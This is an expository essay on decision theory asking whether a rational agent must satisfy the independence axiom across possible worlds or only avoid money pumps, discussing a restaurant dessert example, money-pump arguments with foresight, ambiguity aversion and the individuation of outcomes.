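# Must a Rational Agent Be Consistent Across Possible Worlds, or Only Immune to Money Pumps?

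## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. On the standard view, expected utility theory, an agent may want almost anything, so long as its preferences are consistent in certain ways. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about what consistency requires. Part of the argument is about the choices an agent would make in different circumstances, only some of which will ever arise. All of those choices may have to be consistent with one another, or it may be enough that nobody can exploit the agent in the circumstances that do arise.

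The question arises even in a choice of dessert. A diner is on his way to a restaurant, where he will order either ice cream or cake. If the waiter tells him that the kitchen has both, he will order ice cream. If the waiter instead tells him that there is an even chance that the kitchen has run out of both, and asks which he wants if it hasn't, he will ask for cake. He cares only about which dessert he eats, if any.

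His switch looks odd. If the kitchen has run out, his order makes no difference, and if it hasn't, he is choosing between ice cream and cake, just as he would be with a fully stocked kitchen. But it isn't obvious that he has done anything wrong. He will order only once, nobody has tricked him out of any money, and he would order the same way whenever a waiter told him the same thing.

### Preferences, lotteries and policies

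An agent prefers one option to another when it judges the first more desirable, and is indifferent between them when it judges them equally desirable. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that many economists use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice.

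The agent ultimately cares about outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything that matters to the agent. The restaurant example stipulates that the diner doesn't mind missing out on ice cream more than missing out on cake. If he did, going without dessert after ordering ice cream would be a different outcome from going without after ordering cake, which would easily explain his switch.

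A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A diner who asks for cake when the kitchen may be empty faces a lottery, with a one-half chance of cake and a one-half chance of nothing. A certain outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome. Lotteries are mixed by making them the prizes of another lottery. Suppose the diner tosses a coin and gets the cake-or-nothing lottery on heads and nothing on tails. He then has a one-quarter chance of cake and a three-quarters chance of nothing, and the standard theory treats this two-stage gamble as identical to a one-stage gamble with those probabilities.

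The remaining terms concern situations that may or may not arise. A scenario is a possible world, or way things may turn out, in which the agent faces a particular choice. The diner has two, one in which the waiter is sure of the kitchen and one in which the waiter is in doubt. His prior consists of the probabilities he gives to the scenarios before he learns which one he is in. A policy is a rule that fixes what he does in every scenario, given what he would know there. With two scenarios and two possible orders in each, he has four policies to choose from, and the prior turns each of them into one overall lottery. If he thinks the two scenarios equally likely, the lotteries are these:

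| Policy | Ice cream | Cake | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream in both scenarios | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ice cream if the waiter is sure, cake if in doubt | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cake if the waiter is sure, ice cream if in doubt | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cake in both scenarios | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The second row is the diner's actual policy. When he compares the four rows on his way to the restaurant, he judges ex ante, before he learns which scenario he is in. After the waiter speaks, he judges ex post and compares only two lotteries, the one he would get by ordering ice cream and the one he would get by ordering cake.

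### The four axioms and their theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. Textbooks now usually give four conditions, worded slightly differently from the original, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
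- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good, in its judgement, as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a mixture of A with some chance of C to a mixture of B with the same chance of C.

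All four axioms have critics. Steele and Stefánsson question completeness because they doubt that an agent must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Continuity can look absurd because it seems to commit people to risking their lives for ten dollars if the probability of death is small enough. Steele and Stefánsson answer that people already do this whenever they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

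The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently holds A. This person will swap A for C, then C for B, and will then pay a little to swap B for A. They then hold A again but have less money. Gustafsson adds the condition that the agent must know in advance the whole series of choices it will face, because being outwitted by somebody with better information is no sign of irrationality.

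The dispute centers on the independence axiom, which ordinary people violate. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. In Steele and Stefánsson's version, someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets against $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the chance at $2,500. But the two choices differ only in what the 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option, so by the independence axiom they should not affect the preference.

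People who choose this way can explain that taking the gamble in the first choice means giving up a sure gain and accepting a small risk of getting nothing, while the second choice offers no sure gain to give up. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this is a good reason or a natural mistake.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms with a rule for choosing. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is some way of assigning a number, a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

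EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here the O's are the outcomes of lottery L, the p's are their probabilities and u is the agent's utility function.

Steele and Stefánsson use three holidays to show how preferences determine utilities. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If this person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what the agent prefers.

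No such numbers exist for the diner, so he can't be maximising expected utility. If i, c and n are the utilities of ice cream, cake and nothing, his order when the waiter is sure requires i > c. His order when the waiter is in doubt requires ½c + ½n > ½i + ½n, which simplifies to c > i and contradicts the first requirement.

His choices can still be orderly. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay against the axiom, explains that an agent can drop independence, keep the other three axioms and still rank all lotteries by a numerical score. That score won't be a probability-weighted average of utilities.

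Nobody disputes the theorem itself. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. But the theorem only links the axioms to maximising expected utility. Settling whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms takes a separate argument with substantive assumptions. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that someone who rejects the assumptions of money-pump arguments can reject their conclusions without making any mathematical error.

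Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities are given, but the diner's prior is his own estimate. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for agents who must supply the probabilities themselves. In place of independence he used what he called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, when two acts lead to the same outcome in some states of the world, an agent should ignore those states in choosing between them. The idea behind it is much the same as the idea behind independence, so the dispute remains when agents estimate the probabilities themselves.

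### The exchange of September 2015

Two commenters stated the dispute with unusual directness on LessWrong, a forum where amateurs and professionals discuss rationality. They were discussing Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post *Median utility rather than mean?*, in which he proposed that an agent compare complete policies by their median utility instead of their average. Armstrong acknowledged that such an agent would break the independence axiom, and much of the discussion was about whether that mattered.

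Part of the dispute was about what the axiom is. A commenter called V_V defended it with the example of a customer who orders ice cream over cake and then, on hearing that there is also fruit, switches to cake. Another commenter, AlexMennen, replied that this is a different principle with the same name. That principle concerns extra items on the menu, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom concerns extra chances that come with every item. AlexMennen illustrated a breach of the axiom with a case much like the diner's, in which the customer orders ice cream, hears that there is a 50% chance that both desserts have run out, and asks for cake instead.

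Armstrong saw two reasons to want the independence axiom. The philosophical reason is that some things ought to be irrelevant to a choice. The practical reason, which he thought far more important, is that an agent that violates the axiom may be money-pumped. He thought the practical reason mostly disappears for an agent that picks one policy for its whole life, because it would hardly pick a policy that let others pump it.

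AlexMennen answered with an example of an agent that makes a single choice in each of two scenarios and pays for something in both. A third commenter, Houshalter, objected that an agent with only one decision has nothing to be inconsistent with. AlexMennen agreed that an agent with one decision per world can't be inconsistent within a world, but held that it can still be inconsistent between worlds. Houshalter asked what the complaint was if they both agreed that nothing went wrong within any world. AlexMennen replied, "Inconsistency between different possible worlds is still inconsistency."

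Houshalter then defined consistency in a way that the agent satisfies, since it is "not money pumpable" and "always makes the same decisions given the same information". It will decide differently in different situations, where it has different information, but Houshalter thought that no reasonable definition would count this as inconsistency. AlexMennen returned to the point that such an agent can end up paying for a distribution of outcomes that it could have had for free.

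Houshalter holds the within-world standard, under which consistency requires only that an agent be immune to money pumps and make the same choice when it has the same information. AlexMennen holds the cross-world standard, which also requires the agent's choices in different scenarios to fit one set of preferences that obeys the independence axiom.

### What the two sides disagree about

Everyone in this exchange accepts that an agent may act differently when it knows different things. For example, a walker might leave her umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain and carry it when the forecast gives 60%. Suppose that a dry walk without an umbrella has a utility of 1 for her, a walk with one has 0.8 whatever the weather, and a soaking has 0. Leaving the umbrella behind then has an expected utility of 0.9 on the first forecast and 0.4 on the second, compared with 0.8 for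 taking it, so she is right both times. Her preferences stay the same while her behaviour changes with her information, so she meets both standards.

The diner's behaviour also changes with his information, but no utilities for ice cream, cake and nothing yield both of his orders. Defenders of the within-world standard see no fault in this, while defenders of the cross-world standard think it is what's wrong with his behaviour, even though the waiter told him different things.

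In a sense, the diner does have one set of preferences. He could write down a fixed ranking of the four lotteries his orders can bring him: ice cream for certain, then cake for certain, then an even chance of cake, then an even chance of ice cream. This ranking is complete and transitive, and he follows it in both scenarios, but it violates independence. So the two sides could agree on every fact about him, including that his preferences never change, and still disagree about whether he is consistent.

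This dispute rests on a disagreement about what it takes to prefer one outcome to another. AlexMennen argued that an agent has little claim to prefer A to B if it is indifferent between a 40% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases. The choice makes no difference if C happens, and otherwise it determines whether the agent gets A or B, so a real preference for A should show in the choice. Armstrong disagreed, saying that an agent that reliably picks A over B when C is very unlikely has an excellent claim to prefer A, but a very poor claim to obey independence. AlexMennen thinks a preference between outcomes has to carry over into every gamble that contains them, while Armstrong counts it as a preference even if it holds in only some of those gambles.

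The diner passes the within-world standard in this story, since he orders once and nobody offers him a trade. He might fail it in a longer one. Gustafsson maintains that for any agent that violates independence, there is some series of choices in which it pays for what it could have kept, even though it foresaw the whole series. *On The Independence Axiom* argues instead that an agent can violate the axiom and stay safe by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. If Gustafsson is right, the within-world standard is far more demanding than Houshalter supposed, and the two standards may not differ at all.

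## What the money-pump test catches and what it misses

The standard money pump works on someone whose preferences form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates such a cycle with a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could instead make him an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 for one step in rank, so he prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant. But he won't give up $1,000 for two steps, so he prefers assistant professor to full.

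The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The candidate pays to swap the full professorship for the assistant one because it has a higher salary. He pays again to become an associate professor, because the higher rank costs him only $500 a year, and pays a third time to become a full professor for the same reason. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Judged by his own preferences, no single trade was a mistake, because he preferred each new contract even after paying the fee.

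### Seeing the trades coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a candidate who sees where the trades lead can turn down the first one and keep his money. The pump counts against him only if he knows from the start what the dean will offer, and that knowledge lets him plan.

Decision theorists usually model this kind of planning as backward induction. The agent starts from the last choice it could face, works out what it would do there, and treats that as settled when it considers the choice before it. They call an agent that chooses this way a sophisticated chooser.

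If the candidate reached the dean's third offer, he would be an associate professor who had paid $40, and he would pay another $20 to become a full professor. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to a full professorship and a loss of $60. Refusing it leaves him an assistant professor who has paid $20, which he prefers, so he would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between an assistant professorship for $20 and the full professorship for nothing. He prefers the assistant professorship, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Schick was right that foresight defeats this pump, although it doesn't prevent the first trade.

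In 1997 Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works on sophisticated choosers, although many philosophers had concluded that only the shortsighted need worry about money pumps. The exploiter in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* makes exactly three offers, and if the agent refuses one, he repeats it at the next stage.

Suppose the dean does this. The candidate will accept the last offer whatever it is, because it gives him something he prefers and nothing comes after it. Knowing this, he would accept the second offer too, since refusing would leave him one step further back in his circle of preferences. So at the first offer, he expects to make the other two trades whether or not he accepts. He will end up a full professor who has paid $60 if he accepts, or an associate professor who has paid $40 if he refuses. He prefers the first outcome, so he pays all three times, even though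 he knew the whole plan from the beginning.

This reasoning has a weak point. To decide about the first offer, the candidate has to predict what he would do after refusing it. But if he ought to accept it, refusing is irrational, and a person who has just acted irrationally has some reason to doubt that he will choose well next time. Unless he is confident that he will, he can't complete the calculation.

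### A pump that survives the objection

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes the weak point by putting the payment first. In the professorship case, the dean would first offer to confirm the full professorship for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap the full professorship for the associate one, without a fee. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers to swap it for the assistant one. Accepting any offer ends the meeting, and refusing all three leaves the candidate a full professor with all his money.

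At the third offer he would take the assistant professorship, which he prefers to the full one. So if he refused the second offer, he would end up an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate professor, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 and be a full professor. He pays the $20, although he could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

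To defend this result, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the candidate stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, as long as he has made no mistake. Suppose it is rational to refuse both the first and second offers. Then he reaches the third offer without a mistake and becomes an assistant professor. But he could have foreseen this at the second offer and taken the associate professorship, which he prefers, so refusing the second offer wasn't rational. So if refusing the first offer is rational, he will accept the second. But he prefers a full professorship for $20 to an associate professorship, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either.

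The exploiter can make the loss as large as they like, provided that the agent keeps each preference in the circle even when the preferred option costs one cent more, however high the total price. In a longer series, the last offer might be the assistant professorship for one cent, the one before it the associate professorship for two cents, the one before that the full professorship for three cents, and so on. The agent would always rather accept an offer than go on to the next, so it accepts the first, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz set at just over a million dollars.

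Dougherty's argument in *A Deluxe Money Pump* doesn't use backward induction. His character Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade replaces a pint with one she likes better, whatever she does about the other two offers, so she accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. The argument requires that her choices don't influence one another and that her preference between two flavours doesn't depend on how much ice cream she already has. It also works only for goods that people can own side by side, so it doesn't apply to the candidate, who can hold just one post.

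*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying the dean $20 up front looks rational, given what the candidate would otherwise go on to do. The argument is directed at his preferences, because they are the reason he can't count on himself to refuse three times. He would also keep his money if he could resolve at the start to refuse everything and then do so, but Gustafsson rejects this way out.

### Pumps that run through a lottery

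All these victims violate transitivity. The diner's preferences are transitive but violate independence, so an exploiter needs a different kind of pump for him. Armstrong described this kind of pump in 2009, six years before his exchange with AlexMennen.

Armstrong calls a money pump strong if it returns both parties to exactly where they started, with the same possessions and no lottery having paid out in the meantime. The exploiter can then repeat it until the agent has nothing left. The dean's original pump is strong. A weak pump returns the agent only to where it would have been if it had never traded. A lottery may have paid out along the way, so the exploiter can collect once and then has to wait for another lottery.

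A waiter could run a weak pump on the diner. Suppose the diner has ordered ice cream, then hears there is an even chance that the kitchen has run out of both desserts. He pays ten cents to change his order to cake. The waiter checks, and if the kitchen has both, the diner pays another ten cents to change back to ice cream. If it has neither, he goes without dessert and has still paid ten cents. Either way, he has paid to get what he would have got by leaving his order alone.

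Armstrong proved two results about agents whose preferences are complete and continuous and don't change when someone merely rewords the options. Such an agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. If they are transitive, it is immune to weak pumps if and only if they also satisfy independence.

The proof that violating independence exposes an agent to a weak pump follows the waiter's procedure. If independence fails, there are lotteries A, B, C and D and a probability p such that the agent prefers

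pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)D

even though it finds B at least as good as A, and D at least as good as C. An exploiter who finds the agent holding the second mixture sells it the first. Once the draw has settled which part of the mixture the agent gets, the exploiter offers B in return for A, or D in return for C. The agent accepts and is back where it would have been without trading, less the price of the first trade.

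An agent that satisfies independence is safe from the pump because it will pay to exchange one mixture for another only if the new one is better for at least one result of the draw. If that result comes up, the agent won't accept any trade back to what it would have had, so the exploiter can't be certain of completing the pump.

This equivalence makes Houshalter's demand for immunity to money pumps a demand for independence only if the agent accepts every trade that it finds advantageous, or even just as good, without thinking about what the exploiter will propose next. (Armstrong also defines a strict version, in which every trade has to be an improvement.) He pointed out that an agent that violates independence can see the pump coming and allow for it, and will then behave in that situation as if it satisfied the axiom. If the diner knows that he will want to change back once he hears that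 the kitchen has both desserts, he can leave his order alone and save his ten cents. So the result shows that violating independence makes shortsighted agents exploitable. To exploit sophisticated ones, the exploiter needs something more like the dean's offer of a quick end to the meeting.

### Paying not to find out

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, build such a pump for agents who avoid bets with unknown odds. Their example uses two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the agent has no information about the proportions in the other. One ball will be drawn from each urn. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a $100 ticket on red from the known urn to one on red from the unknown urn, and it has the same preference about black. No probabilities explain both preferences. If red from the unknown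 urn has a probability below one half, black has a probability above one half, and the agent should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who made such cases famous in 1961, denied that people who choose this way must be throwing away utility. Elga and Gustafsson argue that they must be. They first suppose that the agent will learn whether the two balls match in colour, but not what the colours are.

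If the balls match, a ticket on either colour pays from one urn exactly when it pays from the other, so the agent has no reason to prefer the known urn. If they differ, a ticket on red from the known urn pays exactly when a ticket on black from the unknown urn does, and likewise with the colours swapped. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red is then the same as preferring the unknown urn for a bet on black, so the agent can't favour the known urn for both colours. For at least one colour, say red, the agent therefore prefers the known urn before it learns whether the balls match, but is certain to lose that preference whichever answer it gets.

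The pump exploits this change. Suppose the agent holds a ticket with a $1 fee on red from the known urn. It can first pay another $1 to keep the ticket and learn nothing more. If it refuses, it learns whether the balls match and can then exchange its ticket for a no-fee ticket on red from the unknown urn. Suppose also that it dislikes unknown odds enough to prefer the known urn, even for a total of $2, before it learns whether the balls match.

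The agent can foresee that it would make the exchange after either piece of news, because it would no longer prefer the known urn and would save a dollar. The exchange would leave it with the ticket it now likes less, so it pays the second dollar, in effect to avoid learning the news. It could have had the ticket it now prefers for $1 by refusing that payment and then refusing the exchange.

Economists and philosophers had already argued that ambiguity aversion leads to this kind of trouble. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 result, for example, relied on the assumption that agents expect to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this assumption in the same way as in the pump with the payment up front. If refusing to pay the second dollar were rational, the agent would hear the news without having made a mistake, and so would make the exchange. It would have foreseen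 this and preferred to pay, which contradicts the supposition that refusing was rational.

The money-pump argument also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after the news, and that once the agent has learned something, it ignores what its tickets would have paid in circumstances it can now rule out. The last assumption resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, but it concerns only preferences after learning. Defenders of ambiguity aversion reject the sure-thing principle, but several of their theories are compatible with this weaker assumption, so the pump is harder for them to dismiss. It still doesn't catch an agent that decides at the outset to keep its ticket and does so whatever it hears.

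Elga and Gustafsson add that a money pump alone does not show that the preferences it exploits are irrational. One would also have to show that agents without those preferences can escape such pumps, and answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

### A danger or a symptom

Very few people meet an exploiter like the dean. If being vulnerable to a money pump is bad only because someone might exploit it, most people can ignore the vulnerability, and the rest can walk away at the third offer, when they begin to recognize the pattern.

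The philosopher David Lewis thought that this misses the point. He was writing about Dutch books, sets of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. He agreed that few people try to exploit others this way and that one can always refuse to bet with them. But he thought a person open to a Dutch book is irrational whether or not they ever lose money, because they hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

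*Money-Pump Arguments* states a similar view as a principle. If a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. On this view, it doesn't matter how likely a pump is, or even whether the other party means harm. Dougherty suggests imagining his ice-cream seller as a kindly old man who wants people to have the flavour they like.

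If the fault exists without an exploiter, we should be able to show it without one. Gustafsson tried this in 2013 by letting the candidate choose once from all three posts. Nobody offers him a trade, but whichever post he takes, he prefers another.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that this assumes that preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among three. He borrows an example from John Broome. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home would then seem cowardly. Given all three options, he can happily go to Rome. Maurice may not have a real cycle, since staying home is arguably a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering. But Levy argues that even people with a real cycle may have a settled preference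 when they face all three options together.

This seems right about the single choice among three posts, but it doesn't help the candidate against the dean, who never lets him choose from the whole list. Rabinowicz observed that every choice in his own pump is between two options, so it works equally well on people who would know what to pick from all three. Levy also relied on foresight to answer the older, sequential pump, but foresight doesn't protect against the version with the payment up front, published six years later.

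Rabinowicz doubts that his pump proves anyone irrational. He compares the agent at different times to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the couple owns a piano. The wife prefers a boat to the piano and the piano to a caravan, while the husband prefers a caravan to a boat. An exploiter can trade the wife a boat for the piano, trade the husband a caravan for the boat, and then trade the wife the piano for the caravan, charging a fee each time. The couple loses money although neither of them has cyclic preferences or makes a foolish trade. Rabinowicz thinks a single person may likewise choose sensibly at each moment and still lose over time, and that better coordination would be desirable but isn't a requirement of rationality.

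The comparison with a couple is imperfect, as Rabinowicz partly concedes. The couple loses because the two of them want different things, whereas the candidate wants the same things at every stage and knows that he will. Gustafsson similarly argues that an agent's successive selves should be able to coordinate, since they have identical preferences and know exactly what the earlier ones did. The comparison fits better when preferences change with new information, as they do for the ambiguity-averse agent and the diner.

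Others object to calling people pumpable on the basis of trades that nobody offered them. The commenter SilasBarta made this point under another of Armstrong's posts, *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. Researchers who study Allais's problem ask people for two choices but don't then offer the series of trades that would take their money. SilasBarta added that preferring B to A doesn't commit someone to trading A for B whenever anyone asks.

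His opponents in the thread answered that a preference for B is hardly a preference if the person would refuse to trade A for it. They also pointed out that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found people who could be pumped, including one man who kept his inconsistent preferences even after an interviewer explained the problem. But Lichtenstein and Slovic studied a different inconsistency from Allais's, in which people choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other. Their findings therefore don't show what people with Allais preferences would do if offered the trades.

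The complaint is fair against anyone who presents money pumps as a practical danger. If a pump only reveals a fault in someone's preferences, it doesn't matter that nobody ran it. But then there must be some reason other than the lost money to call the preferences faulty, and Lewis's idea of contradictory opinions is easier to apply to the candidate than to the diner. The candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one and the associate to the assistant, yet he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The diner can say that an even chance of cake and a certainty of cake are different things, and that he has one opinion about each.

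### Two situations that never meet

Even an exploiter with unlimited patience has to work within one world. In the pump with the payment up front, the candidate acts only once, but he pays because of the offers that would follow if he refused. Without those later offers, he would keep his contract. The waiter's pump also needed a sequence. It put both of the diner's situations into one evening, so he chose first when he was unsure and again, if the kitchen had both desserts, when he was sure.

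If the diner's two situations belong to separate worlds, nobody can connect them by trading. The waiter is sure in one world and in doubt in the other, but in each the diner orders once and has no more choices to make that evening. Armstrong relied on this in 2015 when he said that violating independence in a single choice of policy causes no actual loss.

The diner faces only one choice in each world, with no trade before or after it, so he cannot be money-pumped. He passes the test with any of his four policies, including the two that no fixed preference between ice cream and cake could explain. Gustafsson could answer that the diner would lose money in some longer series of choices, and that this is enough to show he is irrational. But the diner will never face those choices, and Houshalter was defending an agent with only one decision to make.

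## What it means to choose the same way on the same information

Houshalter's definition of consistency required an agent to be immune to money pumps and to always make the same decision when it has the same information. The diner meets the second condition, since his order depends only on what the waiter tells him.

Economists build the condition into their definition of a plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, sort the moments at which an agent has to act into information sets. Two moments belong to the same set if the agent can't tell them apart. A policy then assigns one action to each information set. In symbols, if h and h′ are moments in the same information set, a policy f must satisfy

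f(h) = f(h′)

In other words, the agent's choice is a function of its information. Any fixed rule for choosing an action based on information satisfies the condition. If a waiter might make any of ten announcements about three desserts, a customer has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible policies, and all of them satisfy the condition. One is to order the dessert that comes last in the alphabet if the announcement has an odd number of words, and the one that comes first otherwise. The job candidate with circular preferences also satisfies the condition, since he always responds to the same offer in the same way. So does someone who decides by tossing a coin, if the result is part of his information.

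An agent fails this condition only by acting in two different ways on the same information. But an agent accused of failing can always point to some difference between the two occasions, such as the day of the week. The condition therefore rules out nothing until we decide which differences count.

### The rest of the menu

If the menu counts as information, V_V's customer chooses consistently, because he switched from ice cream to cake just after learning about the fruit. His behaviour still looks strange. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) uses nearly the same example, with apple pie, brownies and crème caramel, to illustrate choices that raise doubts about a person's rationality.

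The customer violates Chernoff's condition, which says that someone who picks x and rejects y from one menu shouldn't pick y from a longer menu that still includes x.

The diner doesn't violate this condition, which was the point of AlexMennen's correction. The news that the kitchen may have run out changes his chance of getting what he orders, but it adds nothing to the menu.

An agent that ranks gambles by their median outcome has only one of the two faults. It works out each gamble's median without looking at the other gambles, so, as Armstrong pointed out in the thread, extra options on the menu can't reverse its preference between two of them. But it violates the independence axiom. It prefers $10 to $5, yet it is indifferent between a 40% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of $5, because both gambles have a median outcome of $0.

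An agent can reasonably change its choice when the menu grows. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a customer who orders fish when the menu lists only steak and fish. When the waiter mentions that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, the customer changes his order to steak. He prefers steak if the kitchen can cook it well, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails.

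The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a party guest who takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple because he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If the tray had two apples, he would take one.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, explain how these two cases differ. The restaurant customer cares about the quality of the steak, which he could describe without mentioning the menu. He uses the menu only as evidence of that quality, just as the walker uses a forecast as evidence about rain. The guest learns nothing about apples from seeing a second one. He doesn't want to take the last apple, and he can't state that concern without referring to what else is on the tray.

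Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded from such cases that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Taking a pear from one tray and an apple from the other makes no sense if the guest wants the tastiest fruit, but it makes sense if he wants the tastiest fruit he can politely take.

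Sen's argument is awkward for both sides of the dispute. Houshalter's condition refers only to choices and information, and the independence axiom refers only to preferences between lotteries. If Sen is right, violating either one doesn't show that an agent is irrational unless we also know what the agent wants. The dessert example partly supplies this by stipulating that the diner cares only about which dessert he eats, if any. That rules out politeness and doubts about the cook as reasons for his switch. The switch still may not be a mistake, because a person can care only about desserts and have unusual views about how to weigh the chances of getting them.

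### How finely to describe an outcome

One reply to Sen is to include the circumstances in the description of the option. The last apple on a tray and one of two apples are then different options, and the guest can rank a pear above the first and below the second. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if every option includes a description of the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus. Violating Chernoff's condition is then logically impossible, so we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that they satisfy it.

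John Broome raised the same problem for transitivity in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle. The cycle disappears if staying home when he could go mountaineering counts as a different outcome, a cowardly one, from staying home when he could go to Rome.

Splitting "home" in two is plausible in his case, but the same method can remove any cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor who wants only a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about each pairing. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

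Broome solves this by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice may count as such a difference, but Herb's feelings about pairings presumably don't. Alternatively, we can describe outcomes as finely as we like but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in this way. On either approach, some preferences are irrational in themselves, not merely because they conflict with others. Broome concluded that rationality requires more than consistency, contrary to a view philosophers usually trace to David Hume.

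James Dreier tried to defend the Humean view by counting Maurice's preferences as transitive provided that he would rather stay home than go mountaineering if staying home weren't cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, although nothing suggests that she would ever prefer home to skiing.

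Mamou's own view is that decision theory assumes a description containing everything that matters to the agent, and does not assess whether the description is a good one. Filipović replies that the pairing of shares does matter to Herb, so his preferences would count as consistent under this rule. More generally, Filipović argues that if agents' own interests determine what goes into the description, almost any preferences will count as consistent, and that if something else determines it, we need a further theory of what people may reasonably care about.

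The diner could use the same method to answer the charge that he violates independence. Suppose that ice cream has a utility of 1 for him and cake 0.9, while going without dessert has a utility of 0 if he ordered cake and −0.2 if he ordered ice cream. When the waiter is sure, ice cream has the higher utility. When the waiter is in doubt, ordering ice cream has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.2) = 0.4, and ordering cake has ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0 = 0.45. He would then maximise expected utility by ordering ice cream in the first case and cake in the second.

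Defenders of the cross-world standard therefore need some limit on descriptions, or no agent will ever violate the standard. Houshalter needs a similar limit on information, since anyone can pass the same-information test if every detail of the situation counts.

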